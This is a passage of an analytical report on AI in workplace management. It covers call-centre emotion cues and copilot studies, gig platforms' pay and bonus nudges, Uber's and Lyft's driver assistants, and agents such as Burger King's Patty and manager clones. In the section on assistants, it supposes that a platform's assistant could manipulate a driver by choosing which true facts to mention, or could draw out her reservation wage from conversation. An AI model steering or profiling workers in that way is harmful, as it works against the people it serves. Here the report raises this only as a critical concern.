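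Vendors have since added language models to these systems. Cogito's *Augment Humans in Real-Time to Drive Transformative Outcomes* describes the "Agent Smart Summaries" that the company introduced alongside its cues. AWS's *Cogito Dialog*, a listing in Amazon's software marketplace, advertises emotion analysis, conversation analysis and generative AI in one product. In 2024 Verint promoted a set of "Copilot" bots that identify why a customer is calling, search for relevant articles and coach the agent live. The company said that together the bots could double the number of calls a centre handles.

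An automatic summary saves Tomas some typing, but it may also be the only account of the call that his supervisor reads. If it leaves out the customer's threats, the supervisor will see only an unusually long call about a small bill.

A language model can judge from a call's transcript whether Tomas acknowledged the customer's problem in any words, while a phrase list can only check whether he said something specific, such as "I understand". An employer could have a model fill in the evaluation form for every call. Repeating one approved phrase would then be less effective, although errors in the transcript could still cause the model to grade a call wrongly.

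The third addition is suggested wording. In a text chat, an agent can often send the model's draft with one click. Researchers have examined this function in large field studies, so the evidence for it is much better than for emotion cues.

### Evidence on performance

Most of the figures on the effects of emotion cues come from the companies that sell the software. Best Practice AI's *Humana achieves 28-percent increase in customer satisfaction* repeats Cogito's claim that customer satisfaction at Humana rose by 28% and employee engagement by 63%. Cogito's *Extend Care Excellence to Your Call Centers* gives different results for the same client: calls were 7% shorter, agents resolved 6.3% more problems at the first contact, and the net promoter score (the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not) rose by 14%. Neither source compares these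 results with those of similar agents who worked over the same period without the software, so changes in Humana's training or staffing could also explain the improvements.

Results for other clients vary widely. Managers at MetLife reported a 13% rise in satisfaction, while Cogito reported only 3% at another large health insurer. Cogito's *Improving Member Engagment in Disability Insurance* includes a "control group" of non-users, but they may differ from users in other ways. At least some of these clients probably benefited, but vendors choose which clients to write about, so the figures are a poor guide to what the next buyer should expect.

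*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known independent study, covers 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Agents who had an AI assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got one. That gap overstates the assistant's effect, because the agents who got it were already resolving 2.0 an hour without it, and agents also improve with experience. After accounting for such differences, the researchers estimated the effect at 15%.

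The assistant used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The assistant's developers trained the model further on the company's past chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could edit or ignore its suggestions. The company introduced it gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two people ran the training sessions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore use about 3 million chats to compare agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it or never got it. Managers chose who got it first, so this was not a randomised trial, although the results for speed held up when the researchers used the date each agent's team started instead of the agent's own start date.

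Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, resolving about 30% more problems per hour. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. They also seem to have learned from it, because they remained more productive than before when the assistant was briefly out of service. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

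Customers wrote to agents in a friendlier tone and asked for a supervisor less often. But their satisfaction in surveys did not change, so the friendlier tone should not count as proof of better service.

Fewer agents quit, and the drop was mainly among newer ones. Brynjolfsson told CBS News' *Can AI help customer service reps help customers better?* that workers seemed happier and enjoyed the job more. That is plausible, but money may also have been a reason. Managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up 20 to 40% of an agent's take-home pay, but the researchers had no data on individual pay.

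Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, ran a stricter test at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave an assistant to a random half of 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. Agents with the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter. Average ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and the researchers estimate that the effects of using them were around four times as large.

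Customers came back with the same problem as often as before. The assistant could help an agent explain the refund rules but could not change them.

The effect varied widely between agents. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest initial ratings and fell by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. Customers of the top group also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues suspect that these agents began switching to other chats more often and left customers waiting, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the decline itself.

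Both studies point towards letting agents choose whether to follow the suggestions. An employer that scored everyone on how closely they followed them would push its best agents towards advice that seems to make their work worse.

Agents' reactions can also depend on the rest of their job. *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, a field study by Zhang and Narayandas at a meal-delivery company, found that AI improved the mood of agents who worked only in chat but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels, perhaps because the work in those channels now seemed worse than chat.

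None of this research tested software that prompts agents to sound warmer on the phone. A suggested reply can give new agents a fact or solution they didn't have, whereas a heart icon mostly reminds them of something they already know. The 15% gain is therefore weak evidence about the effect of emotion cues, and most of the evidence on those still comes from vendors.

### The employers' case

Employers still have good reasons to want parts of these systems, including consistency. Supervisors differ in how strictly they mark, and some have favourites. A program applies the same rules to everyone, even if it misreads some people more often than others.

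Training is a stronger reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of call-centre agents leave each year and that each departure costs an American firm $10,000 to $20,000. Supervisors spend much of their time coaching replacements. A tool that helps newcomers perform like agents with several more months of experience is valuable to the firm, and it probably makes their first weeks less miserable too.

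If a supervisor samples 2% of calls, customers' abuse of an agent will usually go unnoticed unless the agent reports it. A live alert lets the supervisor take over while the customer is still shouting. This use also relies less on the software's judgement, because the supervisor listens before acting and a false alarm does not harm the agent. It would be worth testing properly. Customers became politer in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, but the software there helped agents with their replies and did not alert supervisors.

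### The same score as advice and as evaluation

*AI and Job Quality*, a study by the non-profit Partnership on AI, includes call-centre agents in India whose employers had different rules for using similar software. The software suggested solutions, warned agents when a conversation sounded emotionally charged, and prompted them to speak more quietly or slowly. Some employers treated these prompts as suggestions, while others expected agents to follow them except perhaps in extreme circumstances. Agents in both groups remembered times when the software had been wrong, but those who could use their own judgement felt more in control of the service they gave.

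Employers also differed in how they used the software's assessments of calls, including predicted customer ratings. Some used them only for coaching, and agents took the advice when it made sense. Others fed them directly into performance evaluations. These evaluations often left out the context of a call, and the results seemed arbitrary to the agents.

The invented detector from earlier, for example, would give Tomas about five flags in a day of 35 calls, three of them wrong. If the flags are only advice, he can ignore the wrong ones, because he was on the calls and knows what happened, and he might find the other two useful. If the flags determine his bonus, the wrong ones cost him money, and the person who decides the bonus may never have heard the calls.

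Evaluation also changes how agents behave. An agent who is free to ignore a cue has no reason to fake a response to it. Once the cue affects pay, agents have a reason to say "sorry" at every opportunity, and the score becomes a worse measure of empathy. An employer can therefore ruin a fairly useful coaching tool by attaching rewards to it.

Partnership on AI reports that workers in the fieldwork liked coaching without the threat of punishment, and that automatic data entry reduced strain on their eyes, wrists and hands. They did not object to the software itself, and some of the benefits they valued most were unrelated to emotion.

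Workers can't easily tell which kind of system they have. A coaching plan built from months of cues contains much of what a manager would need for a disciplinary case, and an employer can start using it for that without installing anything new. A promise that scores are "only for coaching" is more convincing if managers who decide on pay and dismissal can't see them, and if agents can mark a cue as wrong without losing points.

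## How gig platforms steer work through pay, offers and messages

Gig platforms, such as ride-hailing and delivery companies, mostly can't tell workers when to start or which jobs to take, as a call centre can with Tomas. They pay by the job and usually treat workers as independent contractors who may log off or turn a job down. When many drivers would rather stay at home on a rainy Friday evening, the platform uses pay, the design of job offers, and messages to make driving look worthwhile.

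Workers value being able to turn down work. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of American platform workers gave control over their schedule as a major reason for taking the work. Lyft wrote in its reply to the report that app-based work fits around people's "real and unpredictable commitments" in ways that nine-to-five jobs don't. The usual ways of steering workers leave them free to refuse work but change the consequences of refusing.

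| Method | What the worker sees | What the platform knows | Behaviour it aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited information | A job offer with some details missing | The customer's price and how it set the worker's pay | Accepting jobs that a better-informed worker might refuse |
| Countdown timer | The seconds left to accept | Which other workers are nearby | A quick yes, without comparing other apps |
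| Next job offered early | A new offer before the current job ends | Where and when the worker will be free | Staying online |
| Target bonus | Cash for a number of jobs by a deadline | Each worker's progress and the likely demand | More jobs, including poorly paid ones |
| Surge display | A map of areas with higher pay | Live requests and every driver's position | Moving to busy areas |
| Ratings and reward tiers | A star average and a list of perks | How ratings affect who gets which offers | Pleasing customers and refusing little |
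| Deactivation | A warning or a locked account | The records behind the decision | Following the platform's rules |

### Offers that call for a quick answer

Human Rights Watch interviewed 95 American platform workers, surveyed 127 in Texas, and read the policies of Amazon Flex, DoorDash, Favor, Instacart, Lyft, Shipt and Uber. All the companies except Amazon Flex, which pays a flat hourly rate, calculate pay with formulas workers can't see.

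Since 2022, Uber's American drivers have been able to see where a trip goes and what it pays before they accept it. They still can't see how Uber sets the pay, and both Uber and Lyft declined to give Human Rights Watch a full list of the factors that determine pay. Shipt, a grocery delivery company, used to pay $5 plus 7.5% of the order, so shoppers could easily check their pay. It now bases pay on its own estimate of the time and effort an order takes.

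*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026), a study of gig work in India, describes job offers with timers of 5 to 10 seconds, pulsing colours and messages such as "Hurry! Surge ends!" It recommends keeping each offer open for at least 30 to 60 seconds. Few people can work out in five seconds whether a distant pick-up is worth the fuel, especially while driving. Platforms do have a good reason to set some limit, because every slow refusal makes the passenger wait longer.

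Offering the next job early reduces drivers' unpaid time between trips, but it also removes the pause in which a tired driver might decide to go home. However, one person Kumar and Narayanan interviewed said that some Indian platforms log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue.

### Why the last trips of a bonus are worth so much

Suppose Leila, a driver, can earn a $40 bonus for completing 20 trips by midnight on Sunday. Spread over all 20 trips, the bonus is worth $2 a trip. But if she has already done 18 and is deciding whether to do two more, it is worth $20 a trip on top of the fares.

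After 19 trips, she gets the $40 only if she completes one more. It would make sense for her to accept a $6 fare with a 20-minute drive to the passenger, although she would have refused it on Tuesday. The platform gets a driver for an unattractive trip without raising the fare.

The bonus is worth less if she might not get two more offers before midnight. If she has an even chance of getting them, staying out is worth $20 on average, minus her fuel and time. The platform can estimate that chance far better than she can, and its own software helps determine it.

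Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 platform executives, researchers and worker advocates, and heard that orders on some platforms slow down as a worker approaches a bonus threshold, which workers see as deliberate. The study has no order records to test this claim. Orders could also slow down because workers chasing the same deadline all stay out for the final hours and share the remaining orders. A platform could show which explanation is right by publishing its logs.

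Bonuses can pay the most for a driver's last trips, which are the most tiring. Uber offered Cindy L., a San Francisco driver who spoke to Human Rights Watch, $150 for 50 trips in four days, $205 for 60 or $270 for 70. The first 50 trips would earn her an average of $3 extra each, the next ten $5.50 and the last ten $6.50. To get the full $270, she would have to average more than 17 trips a day.

Mae D., a courier in Portland, Oregon, pursued a $600 DoorDash bonus for completing 250 deliveries in two months. She realised she would miss it if she was picky, so she took jobs that lost money, including a 60-mile round trip that paid $10. At the US tax authority's rate of 56 cents a mile, that trip cost her about $34. Human Rights Watch analysed her records for 308 orders and found that, after car costs, she made $8.50 an hour without the bonus and $14.04 with it, just above the local minimum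 wage of $14. DoorDash paid the bonus, but if she had stopped after 240 deliveries, she would have earned well under the minimum wage.

Similarly, drivers told Human Rights Watch that they had driven to an area for surge pay and found on arrival that it had ended. The extra pay is meant to attract drivers, so it can end without any deception once enough of them arrive to end the shortage. But the drivers who arrive last have used fuel to get there, and the platform bears none of that cost unless it guarantees the higher rate to everyone who sets off.

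### When refusing a job affects the next offer

Shipt averages a shopper's last 50 customer ratings and offers the best-paid orders to those with the highest averages. Elizabeth S., a shopper in Michigan, received two ratings of four stars out of five in September 2023. She told Human Rights Watch that she usually made $200 on a Sunday, but made less than $150 on a Sunday after those ratings. If her other 48 ratings were perfect, her average was still 4.96. The drop could have been chance, but other shoppers described the same pattern, including one who received a one-star rating because items were out of stock.

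Instacart used to rank its shoppers in a similar way. In 2022 it relaxed the rule so that everyone rated 4.7 or higher had equal priority, then changed it again to favour those who also completed the most deliveries. DoorDash has tested a top tier for couriers who accept at least 70% of offers and make 100 deliveries in 30 days. Couriers who take only the good offers, or split their time between two apps, will struggle to qualify. They can refuse any job, but if they refuse too many, better-paid ones go to other couriers.

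Uber has tied pay more directly to its driver tiers. Uber (2025) announced that from March 2026 drivers at Gold level and above would earn more on most trips, and presented this as a reward for good service.

The threat of deactivation affects even workers who are never deactivated. In the Texas survey, 65 of the 127 workers were fearful or very fearful of it. Forty said they had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform eventually cleared them. Sandra C., a Shipt worker in Austin, got an email saying more than 10% of her deliveries were late, but her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60. She took the online course Shipt required because that seemed easier than appealing, and Shipt then deactivated her for not taking it. Amazon told Human Rights Watch that a human is always involved when it ends a Flex driver's contract.

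These accounts show how the rules work and what can go wrong, but not how often problems occur, because the survey was not a random sample and Human Rights Watch could not verify the answers. The same caution applies to its estimate that the Texas workers earned a median of $5.12 an hour after expenses and the cost of benefits an employer would normally pay for.

### Uber's dynamic pricing in the UK

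*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Uber in the UK, has much better data on pay. British and EU law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. Through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers make these requests, 258 drivers gave the researchers their records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

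Uber used to charge passengers for time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, in which software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers' weekly statements no longer showed what passengers had paid, and Uber barred drivers from asking passengers.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
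|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for jobs | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, counting only trips and driving to pick-ups | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue after driver pay, per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The hourly pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it. They are adjusted for inflation but don't subtract costs such as fuel and insurance. Pay fell 14% with waiting time included but only 3% without it, so most of the loss came from longer waits between jobs. Uber does not pay drivers for that time, so having extra drivers on standby costs it very little.

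The revenue comparison covers longer periods, and its "before" period includes the pandemic, so recovering demand or inflation may explain part of the 38% rise.

Uber responded to press reports that it took a very high share of fares by saying this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for years. The audit partly supports this, because the mean share did stay at 25%, but the share now varies widely between trips. Uber takes more than half the fare on some trips and loses money on others because it pays the driver more than the fare. Its share tends to be largest on expensive trips, and drivers earn less per minute on those.

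Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. These drivers had volunteered through a group that campaigns against Uber's practices, so they may have had more problems than most. More importantly, the researchers could not separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes at the time. For example, drivers blamed the longer waits on a wave of new recruits, which could have come under the old pricing too.

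Binns and colleagues also argue that pay became less predictable. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips and tested how well it predicted pay in another, with 1 meaning perfect predictions and 0 meaning no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would. Drivers who had learned what a trip should pay may well have found their knowledge out of date. However, models trained on 2016 and 2017 predicted 2023 pay fairly well, which is hard to explain if the old patterns had vanished. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so drivers could in principle learn the new system.

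### Whether platforms personalise pay

A platform could go further and pay each worker the least that worker will accept, which economists call a reservation wage. Uber says in its privacy notice that it matches drivers with passengers partly by how likely the driver is to accept a trip, judging from past behaviour. DoorDash also tries to predict which offers a courier will take. Researchers at Columbia University, quoted by Human Rights Watch, warn that such predictions could let platforms learn each worker's reservation wage and tailor offers to it.

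A platform could pay one driver less than another without quoting them different prices for the same trip. Suppose Leila accepts any trip that pays at least $8, while another driver waits for at least $11. If the software always sends the $8 trips to Leila first, she will earn less simply because she has accepted low offers before.

These studies don't show that Uber or DoorDash does this. A proper test would compare what several drivers see when they receive the same offer at the same moment, and the 258 drivers studied, out of about 100,000 in the UK, would rarely overlap like that. In the British data, drivers whose pay held up tended to accept a slightly larger share of offers, which points the other way. Uber may reward drivers for accepting offers rather than exploit their willingness to accept, or the difference may be due to chance.

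Kumar and Narayanan watched a strike in Delhi in which couriers logged off the app. The couriers said the company had cut their pay while new recruits earned more for the same work. Some couriers whose pay had not changed joined in, and the strike ended when the company raised payouts. Other interviewees described pay breakdowns that nobody could follow, and a food courier who lost 3,200 rupees over one customer's complaint. One interviewee defended the market, saying that workers leave platforms that don't pay clearly or fairly. Some apps also show workers their earnings in real time.

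Drivers have gone to court in the Netherlands to get more of this information from Uber and Ola, and the EU's Platform Work Directive also addresses it.

### A survey of 464 Indian gig workers

Many of the workers Kumar and Narayanan met attributed software's decisions to people, such as "a team in Bangalore". *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when workers can feel such control but find it hard to interpret. It draws on a survey of 464 Indian workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and parcel delivery.

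The survey asked workers how much support they got from the platform (training, fair pay, clear feedback), how strongly the app controlled them, and how well they thought they performed. Workers who got more support felt more loyal and rated their own performance higher. This link was weakest, at 0.041, for the middle half of workers ranked by how much control they reported. It was 0.088 for the quarter who reported the least control and 0.092 for the quarter who reported the most. The link between support and well-being was about the same at every level of control.

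Arunkumar and colleagues call the weak zone the "murky middle". They argue that moderate control restricts workers without making the rules clear enough to follow, whereas strict control can work if the rules are transparent. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Its questions measured how strong the control felt, not how clear it was, so the results don't show whether workers in the middle found their apps harder to understand than the others did.

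In the survey, support from the platform seems to help workers' performance less under moderate control than under low or high control. The survey did not find that workers perform worst under moderate control. This dip in the effect of support disappeared when the researchers used a simpler linear method. They regard that as a reason to prefer flexible methods, but it also means that the result depends on the choice of method. Workers also answered only once, so the survey can't show what caused what, and they rated their own performance.

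### AI assistants from Uber and Lyft

Uber drivers who can't interpret the app can now ask it questions through Uber Assistant, which uses OpenAI's language models. OpenAI (2026) reports that a test version had reached hundreds of thousands of American drivers by May 2026. Drivers can ask where to wait, whether the airport is worth the trip, whether to switch to food delivery at lunchtime, or why today's earnings look different. The assistant summarises Uber's data on demand and earnings, and drivers can ask follow-up questions.

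Lyft's support agent, which runs on Anthropic's language model Claude, handles problems such as missing earnings. Lyft (2025) says the agent can see a driver's recent rides and payments and act on them, and that it cut the average time to resolve a problem by 87%. Lyft's Earnings Assistant works more like a planner than a chatbot. According to AIM Research's *Lyft’s New AI Feature Could Transform the Future of Gig Work*, a driver sets an earnings target for the day, and the app draws up a plan and sends notifications to keep the driver on course. A report carried by index.vn says the planning feature is available across the US but that Lyft was still testing the real-time guidance.

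Both companies say that these tools help drivers use their time better, but they say much less about refusals and appeals. OpenAI does not say what Uber Assistant tells a driver who asks whether turning down trips will count against her, or how to challenge a deactivation. Lyft says that its agent handles account problems, but not whether the agent can overturn a deactivation or how often it finds in the driver's favour. A shorter average resolution time does not show that the agent's answers are right, because quick wrong answers would also reduce the average.

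Workers in India told Kumar and Narayanan that chat support was good for urgent problems, such as a cancelled order, but poor for disputes over pay, penalties and deactivations. "The chatbot does not listen to or understand our issues," one said. Newer language models probably interpret such complaints more accurately, but they may have no more power to change the decision.

### The same nudges in a conversation

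A bonus screen shows every driver the same progress bar, but an assistant can choose which facts to mention to each driver. Suppose Leila has done 18 trips and asks an assistant at ten o'clock on Sunday night whether she should go home. It could tell her that she is two trips away from a $40 bonus, or that she has an even chance of getting those trips before midnight and has made $9 an hour since dinner. Both answers could be true, but she would probably stay out after the first and go home after the second.

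An assistant can also collect information that the platform would otherwise have to estimate. If Leila explains that she refused a trip because she never drives for less than $11, she has told the platform her reservation wage. If she mentions that her rent is due on Monday, the platform can infer that she is likely to accept less this weekend. Her earnings target would show roughly when she plans to stop. There is no statement in the company accounts that Uber or Lyft uses conversations to set pay. If they have no plans to do so, they could easily make a clear promise not to.

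The same tool could be very useful to workers. An honest assistant could have warned Mae D. that a $10 delivery would cost her about $34. OpenAI reports that new drivers learn the system faster with Uber Assistant than by trial and error over several hundred trips, which is plausible.

Advice that helps one driver can backfire when an assistant gives it to a thousand. If it sends them all to the airport, they will wait in a longer queue. Passengers will get their cars sooner, and a platform that doesn't pay drivers for waiting has little incentive to prevent the queue.

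No published account of these assistants measures their effect on drivers' hourly pay or working hours. OpenAI reports repeat use and "better time utilization" but gives no figures. Drivers might keep using an assistant because its advice is good or because the app is confusing.

The closest experiment used persuasion to correct workers' beliefs about gig work rather than to steer their work. In *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities*, de Jong, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) showed 236 online crowdworkers five false or misleading statements about gig work, such as that gig workers can make a living at hours convenient for them. All but nine believed at least one. Participants explained why they agreed with a statement, then read a counterargument by an expert or a language model, in some cases tailored to their explanation. Agreement fell after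 every type of counterargument.

A platform's assistant might also be able to strengthen such beliefs, but the experiment did not test this. It also measured opinions right after people read the argument, and a driver who changes her mind about flexibility may still work the same hours. To measure an assistant's effect on drivers, Uber could give it to a random half of a city's drivers and compare the two groups' hours, refusals, and hourly earnings after waiting time and car costs. It would also need to compare whole cities with and without the assistant, because drivers who have it could affect those who don't, for example by joining the same airport queue.

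## Conversational agents that instruct, question and report on staff

The Uber and Lyft assistants answer drivers' questions. Some employers are now testing agents that also listen to staff as they work and report on them to managers. One of the best known is Patty, which speaks to Burger King employees through their headsets.

### Burger King's Patty

Burger King's parent company said in February 2026 that it was testing Patty in 500 US restaurants (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). Patty runs on OpenAI's technology and is the spoken part of a platform called BK Assistant. Verdict Foodservice reports that the platform combines data from drive-through conversations, kitchen equipment and stock systems.

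Employees can ask Patty how to make a menu item or clean a machine, and can tell it to take an item off the digital menus when an ingredient runs out. Patty also alerts managers, for example when the drink machine is low on Diet Coke or a customer scans a code to report a messy bathroom. Much of this is useful. A new employee who forgets what goes in a burger during the lunch rush can ask Patty instead of interrupting a colleague at the grill.

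Patty's way of measuring friendliness is controversial. The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners* reports that Burger King asked franchisees and guests how to measure it, then trained the system to recognise phrases such as "welcome to Burger King", "please" and "thank you". Managers can ask Patty how friendly their restaurant is by this measure. Deseret News (2026) reports that the system listens from when a customer pulls into the drive-through until the interaction ends. The company said it would not listen to all of employees' conversations.

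Burger King told the Associated Press that Patty is a coaching tool and is "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts." The company called the phrases "one of many signals" and said they would help managers recognise good work.

Counting phrases doesn't involve guessing what anyone feels, but it has the same weakness as Genesys's list of scored phrases. An employee who mutters "thank you" forty times an hour will score higher than one who jokes with a regular customer and forgets to say "please".

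Analysing tone of voice is the obvious way to fix this, and Burger King's chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, said the company was "iterating" on how to capture it. The system would then infer emotion rather than just count words, and it would probably make more errors at a drive-through than in a call centre because of engine noise and a cheap speaker.

Burger King is more careful about letting AI talk to customers. It is testing AI ordering in fewer than 100 locations, and The Jerusalem Post reports that the company has no plans to deploy it, citing mixed reactions from customers and mistakes by rivals' chatbots.

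Other fast-food companies already score individual workers. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026) describes a Drivosity app that gives each Domino's delivery a score from 0 to 100 for speed, braking, acceleration and cornering. Corrin Kearney, a driver in North Texas, said that managers there write up anyone who scores below 85 and eventually lock them out of the system. Drivers can lose points for braking hard to avoid a crash. Domino's and Drivosity did not respond to Waite's requests for comment. The app doesn't converse with anyone, but it shows how a Burger King restaurant could use individual friendliness scores if the company changed its policy.

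Patty still seemed to be in use nine months after the announcement. *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) described it in late November as monitoring drive-through workers, and *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (QSR Web, 2026) listed Burger King among the chains using or testing such technology. Neither article gives pilot results or a newer count of restaurants. The company had planned to offer BK Assistant's web and app versions in all its US restaurants by the end of 2026, but this would not necessarily put Patty in every headset.

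Burger King could run a good test of Patty by comparing order errors, complaints and staff turnover at the 500 restaurants that have it with those at similar restaurants that don't. It could also check whether customers notice any difference in friendliness when the phrase count rises.

### Agents in chat, HR and wellbeing

Office workers are more likely to meet an agent in a chat window. A simple, long-established example is Geekbot, a program for the workplace chat service Slack. It sends each member of a team scripted questions, such as what they did yesterday and what is holding them up, and posts the answers in a channel where colleagues and managers can read them and see if any are missing.

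A language model could go further by reading the team's ordinary messages. It could detect that Ines promised a customer a reply by Thursday and never sent one, then remind her or tell her manager. Ines would probably appreciate the reminder but resent the report to her manager, even though the two designs differ only in who gets the message. The software could also be wrong about the missed task, since she may have phoned the customer instead.

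Smart Reports, a feature of the enterprise version of Anthropic's Claude, shows employers how their staff use the AI model. According to InternetUA's *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026), an administrator chooses a team, a period of up to 28 days and the Claude products to cover. Anthropic explains that Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts, groups them by type of work and adds the cost of each group. The report also identifies sessions that produced nothing usable or were unrelated to work.

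Anthropic presents this as a way to see where AI is worth the money and where staff get stuck, which is reasonable for a company to want to know. For example, if ten people each spend an hour a week explaining the same file format to Claude, one shared set of instructions would save them the trouble.

Human resources departments use agents to answer employees' questions. IBM's AskHR covers topics such as leave and benefits, and IBM has reported that it handles 94% of common questions without a person. That figure counts conversations that never reached a human, so it includes people who gave up.

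Conversational agents suit routine questions because they can answer at any hour and as often as an employee asks. Complaints are harder to handle. An employee who asks how to report harassment has nearly made a report, so someone has to decide in advance whether the agent should only explain the policy or also pass the matter on. If it only explains the policy, the employer may never learn of a serious problem, but if it passes the question on without the employee's permission, the employee loses control over when to complain and to whom.

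Wellbeing chatbots raise the most serious privacy questions. Wysa, a mental health chatbot that offers exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, is sold to employers as well as to the public. Employees may find using it easier than phoning a counsellor. But the employer is the customer and will want some evidence that people use it, and in a small office even a count of users can hint at who they are.

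### Digital copies of a manager

An agent could also speak as a particular manager. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, call this a manager clone agent, meaning software trained on a manager's messages and past decisions to do some of the manager's work. Some executives already have public versions, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who released an avatar in 2021, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

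Few people have worked under such a clone, so Hu and colleagues used design fiction, a method in which participants write stories about a technology and then discuss them. They ran six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers. Participants first described times when a manager's presence or absence had mattered in their jobs. They then spent 15 minutes writing a story in which a clone took the manager's place, and the others responded to it in character.

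The researchers found four roles in these stories:

| Role | What participants imagined | A problem they raised |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy presence | A marketing manager's avatar attends a meeting during her family emergency | Staff may feel unworthy of the manager's own time |
| Information conveyor | The clone meets small groups before a general assembly and gathers their concerns | Workers can't tell whether their words reach the manager accurately |
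| Productivity engine | The clone approves invoices, leave and timesheets | The manager may later reverse what it did |
| Leadership amplifier | The clone gives a worker a ranked task list on Monday and answers questions | Junior staff may stop making decisions they should learn to make |

Managers and workers both worried that they would be blamed for what the clone said. One manager imagined coming back to find that he had "carried a lot of blame for things your agent said". A worker expected that she would "probably" be blamed if she followed the clone's advice and it went wrong. Both could happen at once if the company hasn't decided beforehand who is responsible, because everyone can then blame someone else.

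Workers also feared for their careers. A weekly update is partly a chance to impress the boss, and one worker said promotion depends on showing the manager what one's work achieved. A clone might record the achievement perfectly, but the manager would still not remember who was in the room. In one manager's story, he ended up unable to recall new employees' names and faces.

Participants also worried about being watched. A company vice president said workers could feel they had "two leaders", one of them a detached version of their manager who "keeps asking endless questions". Participants wanted limits on what a manager's clone could do, clear labels showing its authority, and a right to ask for a human. One worker insisted that a person review any decision to hire, fire or promote. Several participants doubted that workers could refuse a clone, and expected employers to replace those who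 tried.

Not every story favoured the manager. In one, staff questioned the manager's clone while he was away and uncovered mistakes that led to his demotion. Another worker liked the idea that the clone would remember if the boss gave different instructions on different days.

These futures are imagined, so they can't show how often such things would happen. The group was also narrow, since 11 of the 23 participants had two years of work experience or less and nearly all worked in design, technology, media or similar office jobs. Call-centre agents or fast-food workers, who already take instructions from software, might worry less about losing conversations with their boss and more about their schedules.

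The capabilities below are sorted by how far they have progressed. "Deployed" means that some employers already use the product or can buy it, though there may be few of them.

| Capability | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asking staff scripted questions and posting the answers | Deployed | Geekbot |
| Answering questions about leave and benefits | Deployed | AskHR |
| Offering mental health exercises paid for by the employer | Deployed | Wysa |
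| Summarising staff's AI conversations for administrators | Deployed, but off by default | Smart Reports |
| Answering kitchen questions and counting polite phrases | Pilot in 500 restaurants | Patty |
| Offering the wider platform in every US restaurant | Announced for the end of 2026 | BK Assistant |
| Judging employees' tone at the drive-through | Announced as work in progress | Patty |
| Coaching staff and holding one-to-one meetings as their manager | Proposed | The stories collected by Hu and colleagues |

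### What workers tell the software

A conversation can capture a worker's plans, as well as the reasons and worries that call monitoring misses. An employee asked about two slow weeks might explain that his father is ill and that he is thinking of moving closer to home in March. His manager might be understanding about the illness but pass him over for promotion because he may leave.

One worker in the workshops had struggled to explain her visa to a manager who didn't know the rules, and then had to explain it to others. Participants suggested that a clone could remember the details and pass them on, which would spare her the tiring repetition. The clone would also put her immigration status and its deadlines into a system that her employer controls.

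People type similar things into general-purpose tools. In *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, Illingworth (2026) mentions holiday plans, health questions, applications for other jobs and grievances about a manager. Because people write these things down, an employer doesn't need to infer them from tone of voice. The EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions does not cover written text.

How much people tell an interviewer depends partly on whether they think it is a computer or a person. In a 2014 experiment on health interviews, the psychologist Gale Lucas and colleagues had participants talk to the same kind of animated interviewer, but told some that a computer controlled it and others that a human did. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and showed sadness more openly.

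A later study by Lucas and colleagues is closer to the workplace because it involved American soldiers, whose employer keeps their health records. Soldiers back from a year in Afghanistan reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to an animated interviewer than on either the official health form, which goes on their military record, or an anonymous version of it. A second, larger group showed a similar difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Earlier research had found that soldiers report more symptoms on an anonymous form than on the official one.

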